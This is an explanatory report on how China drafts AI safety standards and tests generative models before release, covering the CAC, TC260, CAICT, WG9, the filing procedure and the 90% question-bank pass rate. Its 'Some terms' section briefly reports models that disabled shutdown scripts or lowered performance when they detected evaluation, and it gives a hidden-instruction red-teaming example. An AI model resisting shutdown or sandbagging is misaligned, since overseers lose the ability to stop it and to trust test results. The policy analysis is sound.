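# Chinese technical standards and evaluation practice for frontier model safety

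## The bodies that write AI standards and test models in China

China has no single agency that checks its most capable AI models for danger. The work falls to an internet regulator, several ministries and their research institutes, a national standards committee and a few government-backed laboratories. Before offering a chatbot to the Chinese public, a company must test it against a written standard and register it with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). The company can also enter the model in voluntary tests, and researchers run other tests that no law requires. Since Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes in late 2023, foreign observers have tried to identify China's equivalent, but about a dozen Chinese bodies each do part of that job.

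### Some terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. One Chinese example is Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, which the state news agency Xinhua includes among the November releases in its monthly review, *综述丨模型迭代注重效能 应用治理同步推进* (2026). Frontier risk is the severe harm that such models could cause or enable, for instance by giving an untrained person step-by-step instructions for making a biological weapon.

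Loss of control is a frontier risk in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), the current national guidance on AI risk, illustrates the early signs with cases from industry reports. Some models that were ordered to shut down altered or disabled the shutdown script and continued the task. Others detected that they were being evaluated and lowered their performance to get a more favourable result, which makes testing harder.

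Anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 2. TC260 notes that users may remove or weaken such a model's safeguards, and that the developer cannot push a fix to every copy.

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, scored in a fixed way so that testers can compare models. TruthfulQA, for example, measures how truthful a model's answers are. Red-teaming means testing a system by attacking it as an adversary would. A tester might hide an instruction in a web page and check whether a model that reads the page obeys it and leaks data.

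The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security. A Chinese "safety test" may therefore concern a model's capacity for harm, its resistance to hackers, its handling of personal data or its compliance with political censorship, and a reader who sees only the English title can easily assume the wrong meaning. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a late-2024 survey of government-linked institutions, notes that Chinese policy documents also use "control" in two senses, sometimes for government power over how people develop and use AI and sometimes for human control of a particular system.

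### The regulator and the standards committee

The CAC matters most, because it can keep a product off the market. Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* describes it as the lead author and enforcer of the country's binding AI rules. It also serves as the office of a Communist Party body, the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, which Xi Jinping used to chair and his chief of staff, Cai Qi, now chairs. Zhuang Rongwen, the CAC's director since 2018, is also a deputy head of the Party's Propaganda Department, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

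Those ties help explain what the agency has tested for. For most of the past five years, Sheehan writes, it concentrated on "content security", meaning the risk that AI output would disrupt existing controls on online speech. The CAC and the bodies under it have moved on to psychological harm, AI-enabled cyberattacks and the hazards of agents (AI systems that plan and act through tools such as a browser) only in roughly the last two years.

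The standards behind the CAC's rules come mostly from TC260, the National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity. TC260 formally belongs to the Standardization Administration of China, which the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) runs, but the CAC has the most say over it. Sheehan lists TC260 among the organisations under the CAC, and the drafting of Framework 3.0 supports this. TC260 prepared that document under the CAC's guidance, and Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) names the CAC's data and technology support centre among the drafters.

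TC260 is also a cybersecurity committee that took on AI, and its meeting schedule still reflects that background. Nine working groups met at its first "Standards Week" of 2026, according to SESEC's *TC260 Standards Week 2026*. They covered subjects such as cryptography, authentication and data security, and only the new WG9 had AI as its named subject.

The standards administration under SAMR represents China in the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. In November 2026, SAMR announced that China and several other countries were drafting an international standard on the risks of generative AI, including deepfakes and the poisoning of models with bad data. Xinhua calls it the first proposal for an international standard on governing generative AI.

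CNCERT, the national computer emergency response centre, is the CAC's technical arm for cyber incidents. It warns the public about vulnerabilities and attacks. It also issued the 2025 version of the national risk framework jointly with TC260.

### The industry ministry and its institutes

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) promotes the use of AI in industry. It co-signs the CAC's AI regulations, and its institutes do much of the technical work behind them. The best known of these institutes is the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), which is both a think tank and a testing body. CAICT has evaluated other organisations' AI systems since 2018. By March 2024, according to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, it had tested more than 60 models from more than 30 organisations, including Huawei and Baidu.

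CAICT also leads the AI Industry Alliance of China (AIIA), which had over 500 members in 2021, most of them large companies that do not specialise in AI. The alliance resembles a trade association but is managed by CAICT, a ministry's institute, so AIIA pledges and tests are usually in large part CAICT's work.

A second MIIT institute, the China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI), develops standards for electronics and information technology and takes part in international standards work. Its May 2023 white paper on AI safety standards listed TC260 as one of three groups in China that had already published standards on the subject.

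In December 2024 MIIT announced its own AI Standardization Technical Committee, with 41 members, including executives from Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei. TechNode (2024) lists model evaluation and AI risk management among the committee's tasks. MIIT's plan for the committee, *工业和信息化部人工智能标准化技术委员会筹建方案*, placed the secretariat at CAICT and included safety governance in the committee's scope. The committee writes industry standards and TC260 drafts national ones, but their subjects overlap.

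Work also overlaps within the ministry. In July 2026 another MIIT body, the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre, began recruiting companies and experts to build a new safety benchmark, although CAICT had run one since 2024. Chen (2026) reports in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that the design covers 31 risks and that the qualities to be measured include content safety, privacy and resistance to manipulation. The centre justified the project by arguing that current frameworks, one of which CAICT runs, fail to meet complex governance needs.

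### The police, the intelligence service and the laboratories

The Ministry of Public Security handles law enforcement in AI regulation and polices companies' network security. Its Third Research Institute contributes technical work. In September 2025, for example, the institute joined China Telecom, Huawei, Ant Group and several universities in publishing a paper on agent security, according to Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *First White Paper on AI Agent Security Governance* (2025).

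It is harder to tell from public documents which government body the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center belongs to. Foreign security researchers generally treat it as part of the Ministry of State Security, the foreign intelligence service, which would fit Sheehan's remark that the ministry takes part in testing for cyber vulnerabilities. The police institute, the evaluation centre, CNCERT and CAICT each supply a vice-chair to WG9, according to Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China #26*.

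WG9's chair, Zhou Bowen, comes from outside the ministries. He directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-backed research institution that mainly aims to support the Chinese AI industry and produce technical breakthroughs. Safety is a secondary but substantial part of its work. The laboratory runs OpenCompass, a widely used evaluation platform, and built SALAD-Bench, a benchmark whose tests include whether a model will help with biological, chemical or cyber weapons.

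The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, or Beijing-AISI, is smaller and devoted entirely to safety. Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, leads it. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* lists it as a Beijing city government effort and dates its founding to September 2024; Asia Society gives February 2025 and places it under the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The earlier date must be closer, since *Chinese AISI Counterparts* describes the institute and went to press before February 2025. Beijing-AISI has no national mandate comparable to those of the British and American institutes, despite its similar English abbreviation.

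Concordia AI is a consultancy with no official powers. It wrote a frontier risk framework with the Shanghai AI Laboratory, collected examples of good safety practice with CAICT, and organises unofficial meetings between Chinese and foreign experts. Much of what English-language readers know about the field comes from its publications. Its reporting is detailed and often critical, but it works with some of the institutions it reports on.

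### Required, voluntary and research tests

When a Chinese company announces that its model has passed a safety evaluation, the announcement could refer to any of three quite different things.

Under the generative AI rules of 2023, a provider must test its service before launch and submit it to the CAC for review, a procedure that English sources usually call filing or registration. TC260's standard sets out what to test. This is the only assessment that can directly block a release, because a provider that fails it cannot lawfully offer the service to the public.

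CAICT runs most of the voluntary testing. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* cites experts who said that companies take part largely because a good score helps sell their products. A company with a poor score loses some advertising but keeps its right to operate. CAICT has tended to publish its safety results without naming the models, so outsiders learn how the field performs overall but seldom which companies did badly.

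In research evaluation, the testers choose the models and questions and publish the results as research. Examples include the Shanghai AI Laboratory's work and FlagEval, a platform from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a state-funded research institute. Such tests can cover dangers that the compulsory test omits. TC260's testing guidance of February 2024, for instance, urged companies to watch for deception and weapons misuse but set no specific tests for either. Research tests can also include political criteria. FlagEval's "safety and values" category checks both whether a model's output could aid a cyberattack and whether it slanders the Communist Party.

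### Why authority is divided

This division predates today's models, and Carnegie Endowment (2022) described separate approaches to governing AI. The CAC was writing binding rules for recommendation algorithms and had a three-year road map, co-signed by nine regulators, for all internet algorithms. Another approach came from CAICT, which was by then running evaluations of "trustworthy AI". Sheehan reports that after ChatGPT appeared, the leadership asked the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, to coordinate AI policy across the ministries. Nobody announced this role publicly, and he cannot say how well the coordination works.

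Asia Society puts more weight on the nature of the technology. Frontier AI affects economic growth, censorship, diplomacy, policing and the military, so "many institutions can claim relevance, while ownership remains blurred". Asia Society also sees the division as deliberate, with Xi balancing the portfolios of his senior colleagues instead of placing AI under one of them. Cai Qi sits above the CAC, while Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing oversees MIIT. Sheehan heard that parts of the bureaucracy even competed in 2024 to own a proposed national AI safety institute. The outcome was the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of existing institutions that does no testing itself.

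The result is what Asia Society calls an "expertise-authority gap". Those who could stop a frontier model's release lack the specialised skill to examine it, and the people who have that skill cannot stop a release. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* judged that if China ever blocked a model because it could copy itself or help to make a bioweapon, the CAC would probably make the decision. The CAC has that power, but much of the technical case would have to come from an institute that does not answer to it.

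Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, views the system more favorably. He calls it flexible and constantly evolving, and credits it with producing detailed regulation without dramatically slowing innovation. But his examples are mainly the control of online information, the labelling of AI-generated content and rules for companion chatbots, all areas where the CAC clearly leads. They provide little evidence about who would act on a dangerous capability.

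The agencies do work together. MIIT and the CAC, under its Party name of the Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, jointly issued the *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2024), the national plan for AI standards. In November 2026, CAICT led 20 organisations in launching a pact on agents at the World Internet Conference, which the CAC hosts (ChinaTechNews, *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact*, 2026). It is difficult to judge from abroad how much rivalry lies behind such joint appearances, and Sheehan labels parts of his own account informed speculation.

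### Timeline

The dates for 2023 and 2024 come from *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, those for 2025 from Asia Society, and those for 2026 from Concordia AI's newsletter and Xinhua.

- July 2023: China issues its interim rules on generative AI, which require safety testing and CAC review before public launch.
- February 2024: TC260 publishes technical guidance on how to carry out that testing.
- September 2024: TC260 releases the first AI Safety Governance Framework, a voluntary guide that covers weapons misuse and loss of control.
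- July 2025: The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI publish their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework.
- 15 September 2025: TC260 and CNCERT release version 2.0 of the governance framework, which adds a system for grading risks.
- 10 February 2026: CAICT releases AI Safety Benchmark 2.0 and brings frontier risks into its scope.
- 20 March 2026: TC260 announces WG9, its working group on AI safety.
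- 14 September 2026: TC260 releases version 3.0 of the governance framework.

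## How an AI safety standard is drafted, approved and enforced

Chinese rules on AI usually state a duty and leave the detail to a standard. For example, a regulation may require companies to label synthetic images, while the standard specifies where the label goes and what it contains. The people who draft the standard therefore decide much of what a company has to do.

Two regulations from the market regulator, SAMR, govern the drafting. The *Measures for the Administration of Compulsory National Standards* (2020) apply to mandatory standards, whose numbers begin with GB. The *Administrative Measures for National Standards* (2022), available in English from SESEC, a European-funded project that follows Chinese standardisation, cover all national standards, including recommended ones, whose numbers begin with GB/T. The 2022 measures replaced rules from 1990 and dropped many of the old planned-economy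 controls, according to *Analysis of the National Standards Management System and Mechanism* (Che, Du and Pang, 2024).

### From proposal to publication

Anyone, including a company or a private citizen, may propose a national standard, but only certain bodies can apply to start the project. For a mandatory standard, the applicant must be a ministry or an agency of similar rank. For a recommended standard, the technical committee (TC260 for AI safety) applies after a ministry or an industry association has looked at the proposal. The application must include a draft text, so some of the drafting happens before the project is officially established.

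SAMR's Standardization Administration decides whether to open the project. It has a specialist institution assess the application and collects public comments online, generally for at least 30 days. Approvals can come in batches. *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee adopted notice on approval of cybersecurity standards* (2025), an entry in the regulation tracker Digital Policy Alert, records the approval of 28 TC260 projects on 22 August 2025.

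A drafting group then writes the full text, and companies have the most influence at this stage. Under TC260's rules, translated by SESEC, the lead organisation must call openly for participants within 30 days. Participants must belong to a TC260 working group and supply technical staff throughout the drafting. The group also writes an explanatory report containing any test results, a comparison with foreign standards and an account of how it handled serious disagreements.

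The draft next goes out for public comment, normally for at least 60 days. For example, TC260 accepted comments on a draft on network storage security for 60 days, from 14 July to 12 September 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, 2025). In urgent cases the responsible ministry can cut the period for a mandatory standard to 30 days. If a mandatory standard departs from international ones and would significantly affect trade, the Standardization Administration must notify the World Trade Organization, which gives foreign governments a chance to object.

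Committee members review the revised draft at a meeting. A national committee has at least 25 members representing producers, operators, users, consumers and the public interest, according to *如何申报国家级 TC 委员*, the Shenzhen Administration for Market Regulation's guide for would-be members. The 2020 measures bar the people who drafted a mandatory standard from reviewing it. If the draft passes, the Standardization Administration approves and publishes it, on the State Council's authority if the standard is mandatory. It must post the text of a mandatory standard online for free within 20 days. Companies then get a transition period before the standard takes effect.

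The official timetable is slow. The final draft of a recommended standard is due 18 months after project approval, with a possible six-month extension. For a mandatory standard, the limit is 24 months with a possible 12-month extension, and final approval can generally take up to two more months. A mandatory standard could therefore take 38 months without missing a deadline, and the models that prompted it would be long out of date by then.

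The CAC can move faster when it wants a standard to accompany one of its own regulations. WG9, TC260's new AI safety group, discussed a mandatory standard for human-like AI services, such as companion chatbots, at its first meeting in March 2026. Its leaders expect approval for publication in April 2027, according to SESEC's *SAC/TC260 First Standards Week of 2026* (2026).

### The kinds of document

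To work out its obligations, a company first has to identify the type of document it is reading. The table lists the types from most to least binding.

| Document | Issuer | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory national standard (GB) | State Council, or the Standardization Administration on its authority | No one may make, sell, import or provide a product or service that fails it |
| Recommended national standard (GB/T) | Standardization Administration | Voluntary, though the state encourages its use, for instance in government procurement |
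| Industry standard | A ministry, for its own sector | Ranks below national standards |
| Group standard | An industry association or alliance | Voluntary for those that choose to adopt it |
| TC260 technical document | TC260 | Guidance that may later become a national standard |
| TC260 practice guide | TC260's secretariat | Advice on applying laws and standards, or on a current problem |

Documents can become higher-level standards. The Standardization Administration may turn a successful group standard into a national one. TC260's testing guidance of February 2024 was the forerunner of GB/T 45654-2025, the recommended standard on which the pre-release test is based. The code GB/Z is also used, for guidance on technology that is still developing.

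The practice guides at the bottom are useful to TC260 because its secretariat can issue them without the full national procedure. In September 2025 it published one on AI emergencies, which Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* describes. The guide sorts incidents into four levels of severity, with mass leaks of sensitive personal data at the second-highest, and explains how companies should report serious incidents to regulators. It mentions AI-driven cyberattacks briefly and does not cover loss of control.

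Most of TC260's early AI output was recommended standards, which rank below mandatory standards and above technical documents and practice guides. According to SESEC (2025), TC260 had published 12 recommended standards, one technical document and three practice guides on AI security when it consulted on its standards plan in early 2025. One mandatory standard was in preparation. These are a small part of China's AI standards. An industry ministry official said in August 2026 that there were nearly 200 "key" ones, as *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (Yan, 2026) reported.

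### How a recommended standard becomes binding

GB/T standards are formally voluntary, but companies often have to follow them in practice.

*还强制性标准以本来面目* (Chen Jun and Liu Jingwei, 2024) argues that even a mandatory standard is not itself law. It binds companies because some law requires them to follow it, which the paper calls an "external constraint". Chinese officials and judges have often seen it differently. In 1999, for example, a division of the Supreme People's Court described mandatory standards as technical norms with the nature of regulations. But the 2020 measures fit the paper's account well, because they require a ministry that wants a mandatory standard to say which authority will enforce it and which existing law or regulation allows that authority to punish violations.

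A recommended standard can also gain force from outside the standard itself. The clearest AI case is GB/T 45654-2025, which covers pre-release testing. Its "GB/T" prefix marks it as voluntary, but the CAC's offices rely on it when they review a service for filing. A provider that tests in some other way therefore has to convince the reviewing official, who can keep its product off the market, that its tests are adequate.

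Buyers can also make a voluntary standard binding in practice by writing it into a tender, because a supplier that wants the contract must then meet it. CESI, the industry ministry's electronics standards institute, announced pilot assessments against one voluntary GB/T standard in the software, internet, finance and defence sectors. SESEC warned European firms that state-affiliated and large private customers might soon ask suppliers for such an assessment, and described the move from voluntary standard to condition of market access as an established Chinese pattern. SESEC's job is to alert exporters, and its forecast may be too strong for this standard.

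Some safeguards for mandatory standards do not apply in the same way to recommended standards, even if a regulator later treats one as a condition of approval. A ministry that proposes a mandatory standard must identify its legal basis in advance, and trading partners may get formal notice.

### From draft to enforcement: the labelling standard

GB 45438-2025, on labelling AI-generated content, shows how the CAC uses a mandatory standard. The 2022 rules on "deep synthesis", the Chinese regulatory term for deepfakes and other generated media, established the principle of labelling but did not specify its technical form. In September 2024 the CAC published draft labelling measures for comment, together with a draft of the standard.

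The State Administration for Market Regulation's final standard, *Cybersecurity technology—Labeling method for content generated by artificial intelligence* (2025), is dated 28 February 2025. In March the CAC and three other agencies issued the matching regulation. Both took effect on 1 September 2025, which gave companies about six months to change their products.

The standard distinguishes explicit labels from implicit ones. An explicit label can be seen or heard, such as a line of text on an image. An implicit label is stored in the file's data, where software can read it but a viewer would normally miss it. Appendices show typical uses and examples of explicit labels, including on the screens people use to interact with an AI service, a level of detail that regulations seldom contain.

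The regulation sets out who has to do what. A commentary on the news site Huanqiu, *给人工智能生成合成内容贴上数字标识*, describes a chain of duties: the service that generates the content labels it, distributors and platforms check it, and users declare AI-generated material they post. The standard describes the label but doesn't assign all these duties. It is needed because each company could otherwise invent its own label, and one platform's software might not recognise another's.

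The 2022 measures on national standards forbid anyone to provide a service that fails a mandatory standard, and the labelling regulation gives the CAC and its partner agencies a specific duty to enforce its requirements. It is unclear how often they have penalised a company for a missing label.

Labelling also suits a mandatory standard well because an inspector can open a file and look for the label. The 2020 measures require every provision of a mandatory standard to be verifiable and workable. This requirement would be much harder to meet for a rule against models resisting shutdown, for example, because testers still disagree about how to measure such behaviour and some models can tell when they are being tested.

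### The standards plan and WG9

TC260 did plan for such risks. Its AI Safety Standards System (V1.0) identifies the standards needed to implement its AI Safety Governance Framework. The committee consulted on the draft from 26 January to 21 February 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 opens consultation on draft "Artificial Intelligence Safety Standard System (V1.0)"* (2025).

Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) counts 24 current and future standards in the plan. Some of the approved or unfinished standards dealt with the misuse of AI for cyberattacks. TC260 also planned standards on loss of control, alignment (making a model's behaviour match human intentions), risk assessment, test benchmarks, agents, and models that handle images or sound as well as text. For loss of control, it proposed a guide to building guardrails, which are technical limits on what a model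 can do. Concordia AI could not tell whether anyone was working on that guide.

These plans may not have been firm. SESEC counted 16 published TC260 AI documents and eight in development at the time, which also makes 24. If the two counts cover the same documents, the standards on loss of control were planned but did not yet have a project.

In March 2025 the industry ministry's AI standards committee released a parallel draft programme, which included standards on interpretability (methods for working out why a model behaves as it does), risk classification and the safety of agents. The committee hoped to finish them within two to three years. As industry standards, they would rank below TC260's national standards.

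TC260 announced WG9 on 20 March 2026. Until then, a group on emerging technologies had handled most of the committee's AI safety work alongside subjects such as quantum computing. WG9's chair, Zhou Bowen, and its four vice-chairs all come from state-backed institutions, and no company holds a leading post.

Companies can join as members if they are registered in China and work in the field, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee opened solicitation on membership* (2026). By April the group had 89 member organisations, including the Chinese units of Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Dell, Siemens and Fujifilm.

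On 4 April TC260 published six priority areas for 2026, which *AI Safety in China #26* takes to be WG9's most immediate drafting work:

- classifying and grading the security of AI applications
- assessing the maturity of AI security capabilities
- human-like interactive services
- agent safety
- safety guardrails
- data security and personal information.

WG9 met again in Shanghai on 12 and 13 May and discussed 16 proposed national standards. Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026) reports that over 350 people attended from more than 200 organisations, over twice the number of member organisations a month earlier.

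Guardrails and agents appear in both the 2025 plan and the 2026 priorities, but loss of control and alignment appear only in the plan. At WG9's first meeting, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance", but the items in SESEC's *Agenda of SAC/TC260 First Standards Week of 2026* (2026) are mostly about specific products and uses, such as code generation, government use of large models, the protection of minors and the detection of synthetic content. No title mentions loss of control or weapons. Titles are weak evidence of a standard's scope, though, and the proposed standard on classifying and grading applications could cover severe harms under a general heading.

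WG9's mandate includes proposing a structured system of AI safety standards, so a second version of the plan would be a natural early product. None had appeared by about April 2026. The governance framework has since reached version 3.0, so the existing plan, which is built around the 2024 version, is two editions behind. A new plan would be the best public sign of whether WG9 intends to write tests for frontier risks.

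### What the Cybersecurity Law adds

A national law could give this work a firmer basis. On 28 October 2025 China revised its 2017 Cybersecurity Law for the first time and added Article 20, on AI. The article commits the state to supporting AI research and the supply of data and computing power, improving ethics guidelines, and strengthening risk monitoring, evaluation and safety oversight. It also encourages the use of AI in managing cybersecurity.

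Article 20 places no new duty on developers. Concordia AI notes that it is in the chapter on what the state will support and promote, and that it does not address particular dangers such as AI-assisted hacking. A company that had never tested its model for loss of control would not break the article. The article may still help a regulator justify new rules on evaluation, but those rules would have to come from elsewhere.

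So far the rules have come mostly from the CAC, with TC260 filling in the detail. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argued that the CAC had been in no hurry to issue more binding law after its rules on generative AI, and had kept its influence through TC260's technical work and the yearly updates to the framework. That now looks only partly right, because in April 2026 the CAC issued binding measures on human-like AI services, with the mandatory standard to follow. The description still holds for frontier risks, since the Carnegie Endowment described the framework as a possible preview of standards and regulations but not a binding document.

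### Company influence over the drafting

An obvious objection to this system is that companies help to write the rules meant to restrain them. China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms operator, leads the drafting of the mandatory standard on agents. Alibaba Cloud, Huawei, Xiaomi and Ant Group helped to write TC260's draft practice guide on the security of AI applications (2026). The requirement to supply technical staff throughout favours large firms, because start-ups and consumer groups can seldom spare an engineer for a year or more.

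Foreign companies have complained of being excluded from standards work. The 2020 measures give them an equal right to take part in mandatory standards, but SESEC, commenting on those measures, wrote of "many cases" in which they were excluded. WG9's membership list is more encouraging because it includes foreign companies, though membership does not guarantee a place in a particular drafting group.

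The case for involving companies is mainly practical. Drafters have to decide which of an agent's actions need human approval, how software should record them and how a tester can check that the record is complete. A regulator alone could easily write a requirement that no product can meet, or that products can all meet without becoming safer. Some drafters also have more to lose from unsafe AI than to gain from selling it. Those listed in the practice guide include two large state banks, information centres serving the health and education authorities, and security bodies such as CNCERT.

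State bodies also control the main decisions. Wang Jingtao, a deputy director of the CAC, chairs TC260. Only a ministry or similar agency can apply for a mandatory standard, and the Standardization Administration can refuse to open the project or to publish the result. The public can find out who drafted a mandatory standard. Its foreword must omit the drafters' names, but the explanatory report that accompanies the consultation draft must list them and their employers.

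The ban on reviewing one's own work offers limited protection because it applies to the individuals who drafted a mandatory standard and does not mention their colleagues. A company could in principle have one employee in the drafting group and another on the committee.

Companies are more likely to influence which frontier risks get a standard, and when, than what the standard says. When the agent standard was discussed, some participants argued that the technology was immature, that the definition of an agent was unclear and that binding rules at this stage could hold back innovation. These are reasonable points about agents, and they would apply more strongly to loss of control, where the tests are less settled. A company with doubts about a loss-of-control standard would not need to weaken the draft if no ministry had proposed one. But caution among experts could also keep such a standard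 from being proposed, and the public record does not show whether that caution or company influence is responsible.

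## The safety test a generative AI service must pass before public release

The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and six other agencies issued on 10 July 2023, require providers to test a public chatbot or image generator and file the results with the CAC. The test mostly checks whether a model's answers break political, social or commercial rules, and hardly covers what the model could help someone do.

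### Which services have to file

The Measures apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. The filing duty covers those with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", a phrase Chinese regulators use for services that could spread information widely or move people to act. According to ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, in practice this covers all typical chatbots and image generators, including those accessed through a programming interface (API). Companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public are exempt (Zou and Zhang, 2025, *Navigating China’s regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models*).

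A company that builds its own model needs a full filing. One that only calls an already filed model through an API can instead register with the local CAC office, which is a lighter procedure. AppInChina's *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, a guide from a firm that sells services to foreign app publishers, bases the distinction on whether the company changes the model's weights. A company that writes its own prompts can probably just register, while one that retrains the model or merges it with another will probably have to file.

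By the end of 2024 the CAC had filed 302 services, 238 of them that year, and local offices had registered another 105 applications, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*. The pace has since picked up. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) records 72 new services and 49 new applications for March and April 2026.

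Foreign accounts often confuse this procedure with the older algorithm filing, which began with recommendation systems. According to ChinaTalk, the algorithm filing is largely a formality, while the filing for generative models is much harder. Regulators do not give the generative model filing a separate name, and the Measures mention only a security assessment and the algorithm filing, so outsiders have had to piece together how it works.

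### From application to decision

The provider assembles a file on its own model. A commercial compliance guide from Tech Jacks Solutions lists an application form, a safety self-assessment, the keywords the service filters, the test questions and the rules for labelling training data. The self-assessment is the most important part. Under TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003, 2024), the provider marks each provision "conforms", "does not conform" or "not applicable" and attaches evidence. The provider can hire an outside assessor. If it assesses itself, its legal representative, the manager in charge of the assessment and the manager in charge of the assessment's legality must all sign the report.

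The provincial office of the CAC reviews the file first, then the national office reviews it. Tech Jacks Solutions estimates that the whole process takes three to six months, compared with two or three months for a registration, which goes no further than the provincial level.

Officials also test the model themselves, in several rounds according to ChinaTalk. The CAC does not publish its questions or its pass mark, so a company that meets the written standard can't be sure of passing. The Measures also require providers to cooperate with inspections and explain where their training data came from, how they labelled it and how their algorithms work.

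An application that falls short of a requirement in TC260-003 can still be approved if the provider shows that a different measure achieves the same effect or submits a plan for meeting the requirement later. If the CAC still refuses, the company cannot lawfully launch the service, and its practical remedy is to change the model or its filters and reapply. The CAC publishes the names of the services it approves but not those it rejects, so outsiders cannot calculate the refusal rate.

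After approval, the provider must keep staff to monitor the service, handle complaints and run a new in-house assessment after "important" updates. The standard does not define "important". Regulators can issue a warning, order corrections or suspend the service if the provider breaches the Measures.

### From TC260-003 to GB/T 45654-2025

TC260-003 appeared in February 2024. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, followed on 25 April 2025 and took effect on 1 November that year. The standard is formally voluntary, but it lists support for filing among its purposes (Standardization Administration of China, *Cybersecurity Technology*, 2025). Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and MiniMax helped draft the standard, and all four have to pass the test.

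The new text keeps the main numbers and mostly changes details. It adds checks for backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave) and rules for models that run on a phone or other device. It drops the requirement that anyone building on another company's model choose one that has a filing.

The list of risks was a binding part of the document in 2024, but in 2025 it moved, along with the test methods, to appendices marked "for reference". The main text now requires only one pass rate for a model's answers, 90% acceptable content. Companies preparing a file presumably still follow the appendices, since these are the only detailed public guide to what a reviewer expects.

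CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that translated the Standardization Administration of China's text, doubts that regulators can enforce the text's stricter provisions, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and update their models often.

### Checks on the training data

The standard starts with the training data because a model can reproduce it. Before collecting from a source, such as a website or an open dataset, the provider samples it. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", the provider may not use the source. The provider samples again after collection and applies the same limit.

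The provider then filters all the data. To check the result, people inspect at least 4,000 random items of each type, such as text or images, and at least 96% must be clean. Software also checks at least a tenth of the data, and at least 98% of that must be clean.

Other checks concern paperwork. The provider needs licences or contracts for data it did not produce, consent for personal information, and a record of users' permission if it trains on their conversations. Any foreign data must be combined "reasonably" with domestic data, though the standard gives no ratio. Data labellers may not review their own work, and a reviewer must approve every item used to teach the model safe behaviour.

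### The 31 risks and the question bank

The main test uses a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks in five groups.

| Group | Risks | Examples | Minimum questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Subverting state power, promoting terrorism, pornography, harmful falsehoods | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, gender, age | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, leaking trade secrets | 20 |
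| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, invasion of privacy, harm to health | 20 |
| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Grossly wrong or useless answers in medicine or finance | 20 |

These minimums add up to 1,130 questions, and the provider decides how to distribute the other 870 or more. The bank must cover every language and type of content the service offers, and the provider must update it at least once a month.

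The provider draws at least 1,000 questions at random and has people judge the answers. It then repeats the draw and has software judge the answers, using keywords or a classifier (a model trained to sort text into categories). In each round, at least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks. TC260-003 had required three rounds, one each for human reviewers, keywords and classifiers.

The 90% pass rate applies to the model's direct output, before any filter removes or rewrites it. Because the questions are meant to provoke bad answers, a model that fails a tenth of them will fail much less often in ordinary use, when most people ask for recipes or help with an email.

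### Refusing too little and too much

A company could pass a content test with a model that refuses anything remotely political. To prevent this, the standard requires two more banks of at least 500 questions each.

The first bank contains questions the model should refuse, with at least 20 for each of the 17 political and discrimination risks. The provider samples at least 300, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them.

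The other bank contains questions that the model should answer. They cover China's political system, beliefs, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender, age, occupation and health. The model may refuse no more than 5% of them, again 15 out of 300. A chatbot therefore has to discuss the Chinese political system in terms that pass the first test. Specialised models, such as one that only teaches mathematics, can leave out irrelevant topics as long as they refuse questions about them.

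### A worked example

Suppose a company samples 1,000 questions and its reviewers accept 900 of the answers. The model passes, having given 100 unacceptable answers.

The model's true rate is also uncertain because the test samples only 1,000 answers. For a proportion *p* measured on *n* answers, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), here √(0.9 × 0.1/1,000), or about 0.0095. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times that, roughly 1.9 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be between 88.1% and 91.9%. A model whose true rate was 88% would have only about a 3% chance of reaching 900. A sample of 1,000 questions is therefore reasonably large for common kinds of bad answer.

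(If the bank has only the minimum 2,000 questions, the sample is half of it and the margin shrinks to about 1.3 points. But the result then describes a set of questions that the company wrote itself, which may differ from what users ask.)

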